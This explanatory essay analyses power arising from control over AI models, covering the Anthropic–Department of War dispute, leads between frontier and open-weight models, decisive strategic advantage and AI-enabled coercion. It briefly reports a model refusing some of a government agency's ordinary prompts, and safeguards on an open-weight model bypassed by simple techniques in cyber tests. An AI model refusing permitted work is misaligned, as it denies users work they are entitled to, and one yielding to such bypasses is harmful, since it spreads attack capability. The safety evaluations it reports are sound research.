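# Power from control over decisive AI capabilities

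## Power, authority and control over an AI system

Control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a person, a firm or a state power over others who need the system or cannot defend themselves against it. In February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. Anthropic holds no public office and the Commerce Department operates neither model, so explaining how each could get its way requires some terms from sociology and political science, and some knowledge of what an AI model needs to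 run.

### Power and authority

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. It can rest on force, money, personal charm or possession of a machine. Weber thought this concept very broad, since almost any quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to prevail, and he also defined a narrower one, the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. When they obey because they regard the command as legitimate, the relationship is one of authority, meaning power that belongs to an office or role and that people accept as rightful.

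Weber used banks to distinguish power from authority. A big bank may be strong enough to force other banks into a cartel, and a monopolist can dictate terms to its customers, but that alone gives neither of them authority. The big bank has authority once its managers can give the other banks orders, expect obedience whatever the orders contain, and supervise how the others carry them out. Weber conceded that the transition is gradual, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery. Like the bank before it starts giving orders, an AI company that sells access to a model may have a great deal of power over its customers without having authority over them.

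The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), offered a way to measure power. Dahl imagined a private citizen who stands on a street corner and "commands" the traffic to keep to the right, which it does anyway, and a police officer who makes the traffic turn where it would normally go straight on. Only the officer has power, because only the officer changes what the drivers do. Let w be something that party A does, and x the response of another party. The amount of A's power, M, is then a difference between two probabilities:

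M = P(x if A does w) − P(x if A does not do w)

Suppose the US Senate will vote for higher taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for them on television, and with probability 0.1 if the President stays silent. The President's power over the Senate, on that question and by that means, is the difference between the two, 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, an actor has no power by this measure, regardless of title.

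A full description also covers the base of the power (the resources A can draw on), the means (what A does with them) and the scope (the responses A can obtain). The base has no effect until someone uses it. For an AI company, the model and the data centres are part of the base, a threat to end a customer's access is a means, and the customer's acceptance of a higher price is within the scope. If the customer can switch to an equally good model overnight, the threat hardly changes its response, and M is close to zero.

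Power is therefore power over particular others in particular matters. Dahl asked whether a teacher who can bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon has more power than the New Haven police, who can stop about half the students parking near his office from overstaying the time limit. He concluded that no valid common scale exists. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) likewise treats power as a property of the relationship and not of the person. An AI company may be able to dictate prices to a hospital but have no power over the ministry that controls its exports.

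### Structural sources of power

Susan Strange, in *States and Markets* (1988), called power of Dahl's kind "relational". Germany used it in 1940 when it made neutral Sweden let German troops cross Swedish territory. Strange contrasted it with structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others have to operate. Whoever has structural power changes the range of choices open to others without visibly pressing them towards any one choice. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, oil-producing states were free to turn away the big oil companies, but most found it unacceptable to lose the royalties, which were so much larger than any other income. They could partly challenge the companies only after they had learned the oil business and built up their own finances.

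Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Knowledge is the closest of these to AI. It gives power to those who can develop or acquire something that others want to know, deny them access to it, and control the channels through which it reaches the people they admit. A company does this when it keeps a model on its own servers and lets customers reach it only through its own interface. Strange also considered power over knowledge harder to keep than the other forms, which is a reason not to assume that any AI company's advantage will last. Scholars have used the framework less than its reputation might suggest, and *Strangely Inspired* (2025) argues for reviving it in a modified form.

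A structural source of power is a feature of how people and resources are arranged that gives power to whoever holds a particular position, regardless of their title or character. The idea is broader than Strange's structural power because it includes positions whose holders make demands but set no rules.

One way to identify sources of power is to imagine replacing the person who holds the office or runs the firm, with everything else unchanged, and ask which powers stay with the position, which go with the person, and which remain with whoever controls the machines. In Dahl's example of a police officer directing traffic, any other officer could do the same, so the power stays with the position. Weber's "legal authority" also stays with the position by definition, because people owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and to the official only within the limits of the office. "Charismatic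 authority", which rests on personal trust in one exceptional individual, goes with the person.

The replacement test gives a mixed result for Anthropic's refusal. A different chief executive might well have accepted the military's terms. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The decision to refuse therefore depended on who was in charge, but any successor would have inherited the ability to refuse along with the company's models and contracts. Copies of Claude already running on military contractors' machines would have kept running for whoever operated those machines.

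Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. A founder's reputation may keep the engineers from leaving, in which case the founder's departure also weakens the position. Weber acknowledged that the line between power and authority is similarly blurred in practice, and thought this made clear concepts more necessary.

### What an AI capability needs in order to work

The models at issue are large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of data and can then produce text, write computer code and take actions. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models) can run the model. Most users have neither, so they go to a provider, a firm that runs a model and sells or grants access to it. They may use the provider's own product or connect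 their software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time.

As of December 2026, the strongest models open to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Models now work as agents, using tools and carrying out long tasks without instructions at every step, alone or in large teams. The leading companies do not release everything they have. In April, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (Fried, *Who Governs the Machine?*, Hudson Institute, 2026). In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic,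 OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

The holder of an AI capability is the person, firm or state that actually controls it. To keep the capability usable, a holder needs seven things that other parties can often withhold. The times below are rough and can vary a good deal with local arrangements.

| What the capability needs | Who can typically withhold it | How soon the loss takes effect |
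|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or a host with the only copies | At once for those without a copy; not at all for those who already have one |
| Compute | Cloud companies, chip makers, governments that license chip exports | Minutes to days for rented machines; months or years for a holder who owns its chips and needs new ones |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, governments | Seconds, or as soon as backup supplies run out |
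| Skilled staff | The employees themselves; governments, through visas and security clearances | Usually weeks or months, as faults accumulate and new work stops |
| Access interface | The provider, or a cloud platform that resells the model | Minutes to hours |
| Updates | The developer | Months, since the old version still works while rivals improve |
| Legal permission | Governments and courts | Hours to months, depending on the order |

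A few firms control most of the supply of AI computing power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer that rents its machines could lose the use of its own model if the provider cut off access, even if nobody stole or altered the weights.

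A government can withdraw legal permission to provide an AI system within a day. The US government's directive of 12 June reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the same day that it was removing access, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, Fried explains, so it cut off everyone, including users the order did not cover.

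In March 2026 the chief information officer of the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, as the California court noted in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A customer that has built a model into its daily work may need months to stop using it, even when it chooses to leave.

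A holder can reduce the number of people it relies on. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips doesn't need a provider's interface, and no foreign developer can recall the weights. The government still needs power stations and engineers, and after some years it will need new hardware.

### Technical, contractual and legal control

Technical control is the ability to make a model run, stop or behave differently by acting on its weights, the machines it runs on or its interface. Contractual control is the right, under an agreement, to demand certain uses or forbid others. The holder enforces that right by suing, ending the contract or declining to renew it. Legal control is a state's power to permit, prohibit or compel. A party may have any one of these without the others.

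Anthropic has both technical and contractual control over the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Customers agree to a usage policy, and the company runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov, a version for national security users. The usage policy for the Department of War has always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found this limit to be "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but the tool cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

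Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, told the court at the injunction stage that outside contractors operate the classified cloud systems on which the department uses Claude, and that those systems have no connection to outside networks. He said Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model there. According to the injunction ruling, the department did not dispute this. The department and its contractors thus had a working model that they had no contractual right to use for two purposes, but Anthropic had no technical means of stopping them.

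In June, the Commerce Department had legal control over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but could not turn them off itself, so it had to work through the company that could. Legal control usually takes this form. It is only as quick and precise as the people and systems that carry out the order, and it depends on their obeying it.

Technical control also includes decisions that a developer makes before delivery, above all about training and safeguards. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. A limit like this can stop a user even if nobody at the company has made any decision about that user.

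In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave considerable weight to the influence a developer keeps once a model is in the customer's hands. It upheld a separate order that excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain, although the government had by then dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges held it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This influence is real, especially over later versions of the model, but it is much weaker than the ability to stop a model in the middle of an operation, because Anthropic could not install an update in the department's systems by itself.

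### Coercion and dependence

Control of an AI capability can give an actor power over other people through coercion or dependence. Coercive capacity is the ability to compel others by force or a believable threat of harm, and AI may add to it through weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance. Dependence is how much one actor needs something from another, given how hard it is to get elsewhere. It gives the provider leverage, meaning the concessions it can obtain because the other side relies on it. The provider doesn't need to threaten harm to get these concessions, because it can threaten to withdraw what it supplies. A falling need for human cooperation strengthens both kinds of power, because a ruler or employer who needs fewer people to carry out orders faces fewer people who can refuse.

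Neither route makes the other redundant. Strange agreed with realists in international relations that military force prevails in the last resort, but observed that most relationships never reach that point. A state with overwhelming force may still pay a supplier's price for years because the dispute is not worth fighting over.

One can describe either route before judging how a holder uses the power. Dahl's measure of power, M, compares what people do with and without A's action, and Dahl noted that it does not depend on what A intended. Weber wanted sociologists to put value judgments aside, and classed prophets, war heroes and a possible swindler together as charismatic leaders because their followers treated them alike. Strange had a more practical reason for putting description first. Each political doctrine tends to come with its own method of analysis, designed to reach the conclusion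 its supporters favour, so people who disagree about what to do first need a shared account of how things work. Stead and Hobbs make the same separation for AI, treating the acquisition of power as one component of an extreme risk and its use to disempower a majority as another.

Control of an AI system can also pass to someone new through an election, sale, resignation or theft, and a favourable opinion of the previous holder is then no protection.

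Judges have had to decide whether a supplier's intent matters when assessing the risk it poses. The California court read one statute as covering only suppliers with a hostile purpose, and found no such purpose in Anthropic's conduct. The D.C. Circuit, applying a differently worded statute, held that Claude's capacity to pose a risk was enough, regardless of its developer's intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

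A description of power does not settle who ought to have it. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Fried quotes, Pope Leo XIV rejects the assumption that technical power automatically brings a right to govern. A description must still take some account of intentions, because other people's beliefs about a holder's intentions affect what the holder can do. Strange gives the example of the United States after 1945, whose military and economic strength gave it more influence because many foreigners believed it would use that strength for their benefit too. Similarly, customers who trust an AI provider are likely to be more willing to build their work around its model and to find it harder to leave.

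## When an AI lead is decisive and how long it lasts

A decisive capability settles a conflict of interest in its holder's favour because others cannot match it, defend against it or do without it. Few AI leads are decisive. Rivals must lack both the capability and an adequate defence against it, the capability must affect something they value, and the holder must keep its advantage long enough to use it. A developer that tops every published ranking may still not meet all of these conditions.

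### Four conditions for a decisive capability

Rivals can sometimes match a new capability within months. In spring 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete both simulated networks in that round of testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). By July four closed models on public release had completed the same attack. So had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whether a capability is decisive therefore depends on the opponent. A state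 that threatens another with such attacks must now expect similar attacks in return, but a small firm with no security staff is as exposed as before.

A capability that nobody else has is not decisive if the other side can protect itself. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. The research group Epoch AI gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model used them to build attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Those attacks work only until the update arrives, so even a party that had this capability to itself would have little power over people who could get the fix in time.

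The same group tests how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trail closed ones on this test by about seven months, a similar gap to the one in cybersecurity. But this lead is unlikely to make any government change its policy, or more than a few companies change their prices, because an opponent can do without better advice on assembling furniture.

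The last condition is that an exclusive lead, the period in which one holder has a capability and no rival does, must last longer than the holder needs to put the capability to use. A developer whose model was three months ahead of all others could not use that lead to keep a customer like the US Department of War from leaving. The department allowed itself 180 days to drop Anthropic's products, and competitors would catch up halfway through such a change. Other uses take hours, so a much shorter lead could be enough for them. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about four years, much longer than any gap measured so far between leading AI models and their followers, but a bomb also takes far longer to build and deliver than software.

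### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for a much larger lead, in which a project's technological and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, under which an actor with a DSA can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

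The two definitions differ on how long a lead must last. A one-month lead meets Bostrom's definition if a month is enough to take control, but it fails the stricter one if rivals would later recover, however overwhelming the lead was. The definitions agree when the holder uses the month to stop every rival for good. They disagree when a holder could dominate, chooses not to, and is then overtaken. Bostrom's definition implies that this holder had a DSA and didn't use it, while under the stricter one it never had a DSA. Patell and Guest do not keep entirely to their own wording, since they also discuss adversaries who expect an American DSA to be temporary, which makes sense only under Bostrom's definition.

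A DSA on either definition requires far more than a decisive capability, which need only settle one conflict with particular opponents. A company that can force a hospital to accept its prices, or a state that can shut down a neighbour's ports, has a decisive capability but is nowhere near world domination. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that a DSA is possible, partly because the holder would have to make nuclear retaliation against it tolerable, and they report that Coates considers one unlikely. They add that foreign governments may act on the fear of a DSA whether or not anyone can get one.

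### How much a lead is worth

The advantage from a lead of a given length depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader's capability 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a lead of 3 months | Ratio with a lead of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 month | 8 | 91 |

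The middle row uses a measured rate. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering. Help Net Security reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the cybersecurity trend, and that AISI could not tell whether the rate had changed.

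These figures measure tasks by the time a human expert would need. At a ratio of 1.6, the leader's model can complete 16-hour tasks when its rival's can complete 10-hour ones. That lead is commercially valuable, but it seldom lets one side dictate terms to the other. At a ratio of 91, the leader's model can complete tasks that would take an expert more than five months of full-time work, while the rival's is still limited to 10-hour ones. Arguments for a DSA therefore tend to depend on growth becoming much faster than it is today, especially through AI systems speeding up their own development.

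A simple equation shows what such growth would do to a small lead. Let x be the level of capability and suppose it grows at a rate proportional to its own square:

dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

Here x₀ is the starting level. In ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = x, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast in absolute terms. With dx/dt = x², it improves four times as fast, because a more capable system is also better at making improvements.

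If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0, then by t = 0.5 the leader has reached 2.44 and the follower 2.00, a ratio of 1.22. By t = 0.9 the leader is at 110 and the follower at 10, a ratio of 11. Under exponential growth, the ratio would stay at 1.1.

The follower's delay stays constant in both cases. With the squared equation, the follower reaches each level about 0.09 time units after the leader, or 33 days if a unit is a year. A lead can stay the same length while its value rises more than tenfold, so a measured gap that stays at three or four months does not show that the leader's advantage is constant. The delay grows only if something affects the two sides differently, such as the leader having a larger supply of chips.

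The equation assumes that the follower copies nothing, the two sides share no inputs, and growth has no physical limit. Each assumption supports a different part of the result.

Without copying, the follower cannot keep up with the leader. Suppose the leader's level is x, the follower's level is y, and copying closes the gap between them at a rate c, so that dy/dt = y² + c(x − y). The ratio y/x then rises while y is below c and falls once y is above it. Copying narrows the proportional gap while it is fast compared with the follower's own growth, but self-accelerating growth eventually becomes faster than copying. Under exponential growth, any steady copying eventually closes the proportional gap.

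The leader pulls away only because each side's growth depends on its own level. In reality, both sides may buy chips from the same manufacturers and read the same published research. If these shared inputs determine how fast both sides grow, they grow in proportion and the ratio stays at 1.1, however quickly the inputs expand.

The very large numbers depend on growth having no limit. Without one, the leader in the equation reaches infinity at t = 0.91, which no real process can do. If there is a ceiling at 5, the leader reaches it at t = 0.71, when the follower is at 3.44. The ratio of leader to follower peaks at 1.45, and the lead is gone by t = 0.8 because the follower has reached the ceiling too.

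Some fields will also hit limits sooner than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, combined research effort must grow much faster. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, since researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation. High-energy physics and drug development would speed up less, because they need slow or expensive experiments.

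A lead in advanced AI is therefore likely to produce better software and cyberattacks well before it produces new weapons that someone has to build and test. People and institutions speed up least of all. At ten times the historical pace, a three-month lead would contain two and a half years of technical progress, but the general staff or board of directors deciding how to use it would still have only three months, and their opponents would have no more time than that to respond.

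### Measured gaps between models

Most measurements of AI leads compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

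The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93 days. An open-weight model's gap is smallest on its release day, but even release-day gaps vary widely: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

Other methods give similar results for general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January on Epoch AI's index, up from three months in October 2025. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. It also calculated that open models' capability was doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026).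 If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year, but the slight widening in Epoch AI's figures is a reason to doubt that the rates will continue.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune their models to published questions, deliberately or not. If so, private tests are a better guide to performance on new tasks, and the usual figure of three or four months is too low.

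*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared models on an Epoch AI cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index in October, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) had earlier reported a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the previous version. The gap was four months on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and seven months on simulated attacks that a model has to plan and carry out over many steps. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measurements the gap had narrowed.

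The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is more useful for judging whether a capability is decisive than the length of a lead in months. In the test, models attacked "The Last Ones", a set of about 20 computers on four connected networks. The full attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, and switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure the most they could do. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best American models did so in 6 and 7.

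Kimi K3 thus got 60% as far on average but succeeded about a sixth as often. An attack with many steps magnifies small differences in reliability, since one failure can end it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 93% chance of passing each step would complete the attack about one time in ten, and a model with a 98.7% chance would complete it about two times in three. The real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, but small differences in reliability have a similar effect.

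The difference was larger in a test of writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer. The two institutes gave the models 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Leading American models scored 76.2% on average and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). The American models could run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never could. A model that completes only the earlier stages of an attack is no use to someone who needs full control of a target.

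In December AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that speed, whoever held the lead could use even a few weeks of it, provided they already had targets in mind.

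The test network "The Last Ones" had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The other network, Zero Energy, had automated protection on its machines but nobody, human or AI, responding to incidents. A mistake in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. The tests are good evidence that rivals can lack a capability for some months, but much weaker evidence that well-defended opponents cannot counter it.

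### Leads that public comparisons miss

Public comparisons measure a lead from the date the leader releases a model, but the leader's staff may have been using it for months by then. The actual lead is the public gap plus the time the leader had its model before release, minus the time the follower had its own before release. If the leader uses its model privately for 60 days and the follower uses its own for 10, a public gap of 93 days means an actual lead of 143 days.

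Raschka accepts that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Correcting for this could lengthen or shorten the measured lead, but leading American companies have more reason to hold a model back, because safety worries delay release and a model can be useful inside the company. The comparison also omits models that never go on sale, such as the stronger ones that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold, and outsiders can only guess how much of a lead these give.

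The published gaps exaggerate the leading company's advantage over its closest rival, because they measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed model, and the runner-up is usually another closed model. AISI dates two of the largest jumps it has seen in cyber capability to April 2026, one with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the other with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore much shorter than its lead over Z.ai, at least among models that AISI had tested.

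Which of these leads matters depends on the conflict. A customer bargaining with Anthropic can turn to OpenAI. But in a dispute between the United States and a foreign government, both companies may obey the same export order, so the longer lead is the one that matters to that government.

### What makes a lead last

People who expect leads in AI to grow usually base their argument on AI-driven research. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. This would happen in the way the squared equation describes only if better models made the next improvement come noticeably sooner.

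How much sooner depends partly on which sources of progress AI can speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year, and improvements made after the main training, such as better use of tools, add roughly another factor of three. Together, these trends improve the best models as if developers were using more than 30 times as much computation each year.

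AI systems that do research could speed up work on algorithms and later improvements far more easily than they could speed up the supply of chips. If they doubled the pace of that work, it would contribute a factor of 81 a year instead of 9, while computation would still grow 4.5 times a year. Overall progress would rise from about 5.3 doublings a year to 8.5, which is only 1.6 times as fast. The effect could be even smaller, because testing new ideas also takes computation.

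A single gain of this kind produces faster exponential growth, but the squared equation holds only if every generation of models raises the pace again. The trends above cannot show whether that is happening, because they do not separate the work of AI systems from that of human researchers.

AI-driven research also extends a lead only if the leader's tools are better than its rivals'. If a company sells its best model, competitors can use it for their own research unless the company's terms or safeguards prevent that. Such use makes the model a shared input in the equation instead of an advantage for the leader alone. A company that keeps the model to itself avoids this but gives up revenue it may need for the next generation of chips.

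Compute is harder to share. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, train larger models and put more agents to work, and a rival needs years to build the factories to catch up. But several American companies have a lot of compute, so the imbalance adds more to their joint lead over Chinese developers than to any one company's lead over the others.

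Rivals can get around a developer's secrecy in several ways. One is distillation, in which they train their own model on the outputs of a better one. This takes only ordinary access to the better model and a large number of questions. Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, but that this explains nowhere near all of Kimi K3's strength. He guesses that the model was about six months behind. The newsletter Interconnects holds that distillation contributed little, if anything, and credits Moonshot with being very good at building models.

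The disagreement affects what a leader can do about its followers. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, a company can lengthen its lead by hiding its model's reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. If it accounts for little, these measures will somewhat inconvenience honest customers and hardly slow the followers. Either way, distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so an unreleased model has some protection.

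In autumn 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation while the US government restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) cites an estimate that the gap between American and Chinese AI could grow to nine months, and a report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it lacked chips. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it, because both changes came at once.

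Theft would shorten a lead more abruptly. A rival with enough compute could run stolen weights at once and reach the leader's present level, but it would not learn how to train the next model. Staff who change employers know which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, so a good researcher may help a rival keep up for years. However, they cannot legally take the weights with them, and their new employer has to supply the compute.

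An open-weight release ends exclusivity for everyone at once, and nobody can undo it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found strong abilities of the same kind in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September, and AISI has found that safeguards barely hinder other open-weight models.

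Using a model's capabilities takes the hardware to run it as well as the weights. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A government with its own data centre can keep a downloaded model in case it loses access to a foreign one. Most other users have to rent such a model from a company that has the machines, and that company can cut them off.

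## From capability to coercion

Someone who can run a powerful model can coerce others only by turning the model's abilities into harm that they fear enough to change their behavior. AI helps much more with some parts of that process than with others.

### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making its owner hand it over. An army can take a province by beating the army that defends it, whatever the defenders want. A coercer instead influences the opponent's choices by threatening a loss that the opponent can avoid by giving in. Schelling therefore treated the power to hurt as bargaining power, which works best when its owner does not have to use it.

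Brute force can achieve only what doesn't require the victim's cooperation. A police officer can knock a suspect unconscious, but to make the suspect walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts until the suspect starts moving. A state with superior AI might copy a rival's files or disable its radar by brute force. It would need coercion to make the rival sign a treaty or stop arming an ally, because only the rival can do those things.

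Schelling also observed that two sides' strengths can cancel out, but their abilities to hurt each other do not. A country that would win every battle may still have several of its cities destroyed. Better AI can thus make its holder much stronger than an opponent, but the holder is not safe from that opponent unless the AI also removes the opponent's means of doing harm.

### What a threat needs in order to work

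A coercer needs an instrument that can do harm and a way to reach the target with it. The target must understand the demand, believe the threat and expect relief if it complies. A simple inequality relates the last two requirements to the size of the harm. Let h be the harm, c the cost of complying, p the probability that the target suffers the harm if it refuses, and q the probability that it suffers the harm even if it complies. A target that wants to keep its expected losses low complies when

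c < (p − q) × h

Suppose an attacker threatens to shut down a port, which would cost its owners $100 million, and demands a concession worth $30 million. If the owners expect an attack with probability 0.5 when they refuse and 0.1 when they comply, complying reduces their expected losses from an attack by $40 million, so they should give in. If they come to trust the attacker's promise less and put the probability of an attack after they comply at 0.3, complying reduces those losses by only $20 million, so they should refuse, even though the threat is as strong as before.

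AI contributes most to the instrument, by finding software flaws or speeding up the design of weapons. It can also help an attacker reach the target, for example by working out a path through a network or picking out a vehicle in thousands of satellite images. But the attacker still needs a missile with enough range, or a connection to the target network, which its owners may have cut off from the internet.

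A coercer has to know what the target values, and AI can help by translating and sorting intercepted messages. The target also has to know exactly what will satisfy the coercer, and a better model will not settle that if the coercing government's own ministries disagree about what they want.

Making a threat believable is harder still. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, argues that a country needs more than military capability to persuade others it would fight abroad despite great harm to itself. It must also have the intention, or deliberately acquire it, and communicate it convincingly. AI adds another difficulty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about which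 is ahead. A state that overestimates its lead may threaten one that feels safe, and neither will find out which assessment was correct unless they fight.

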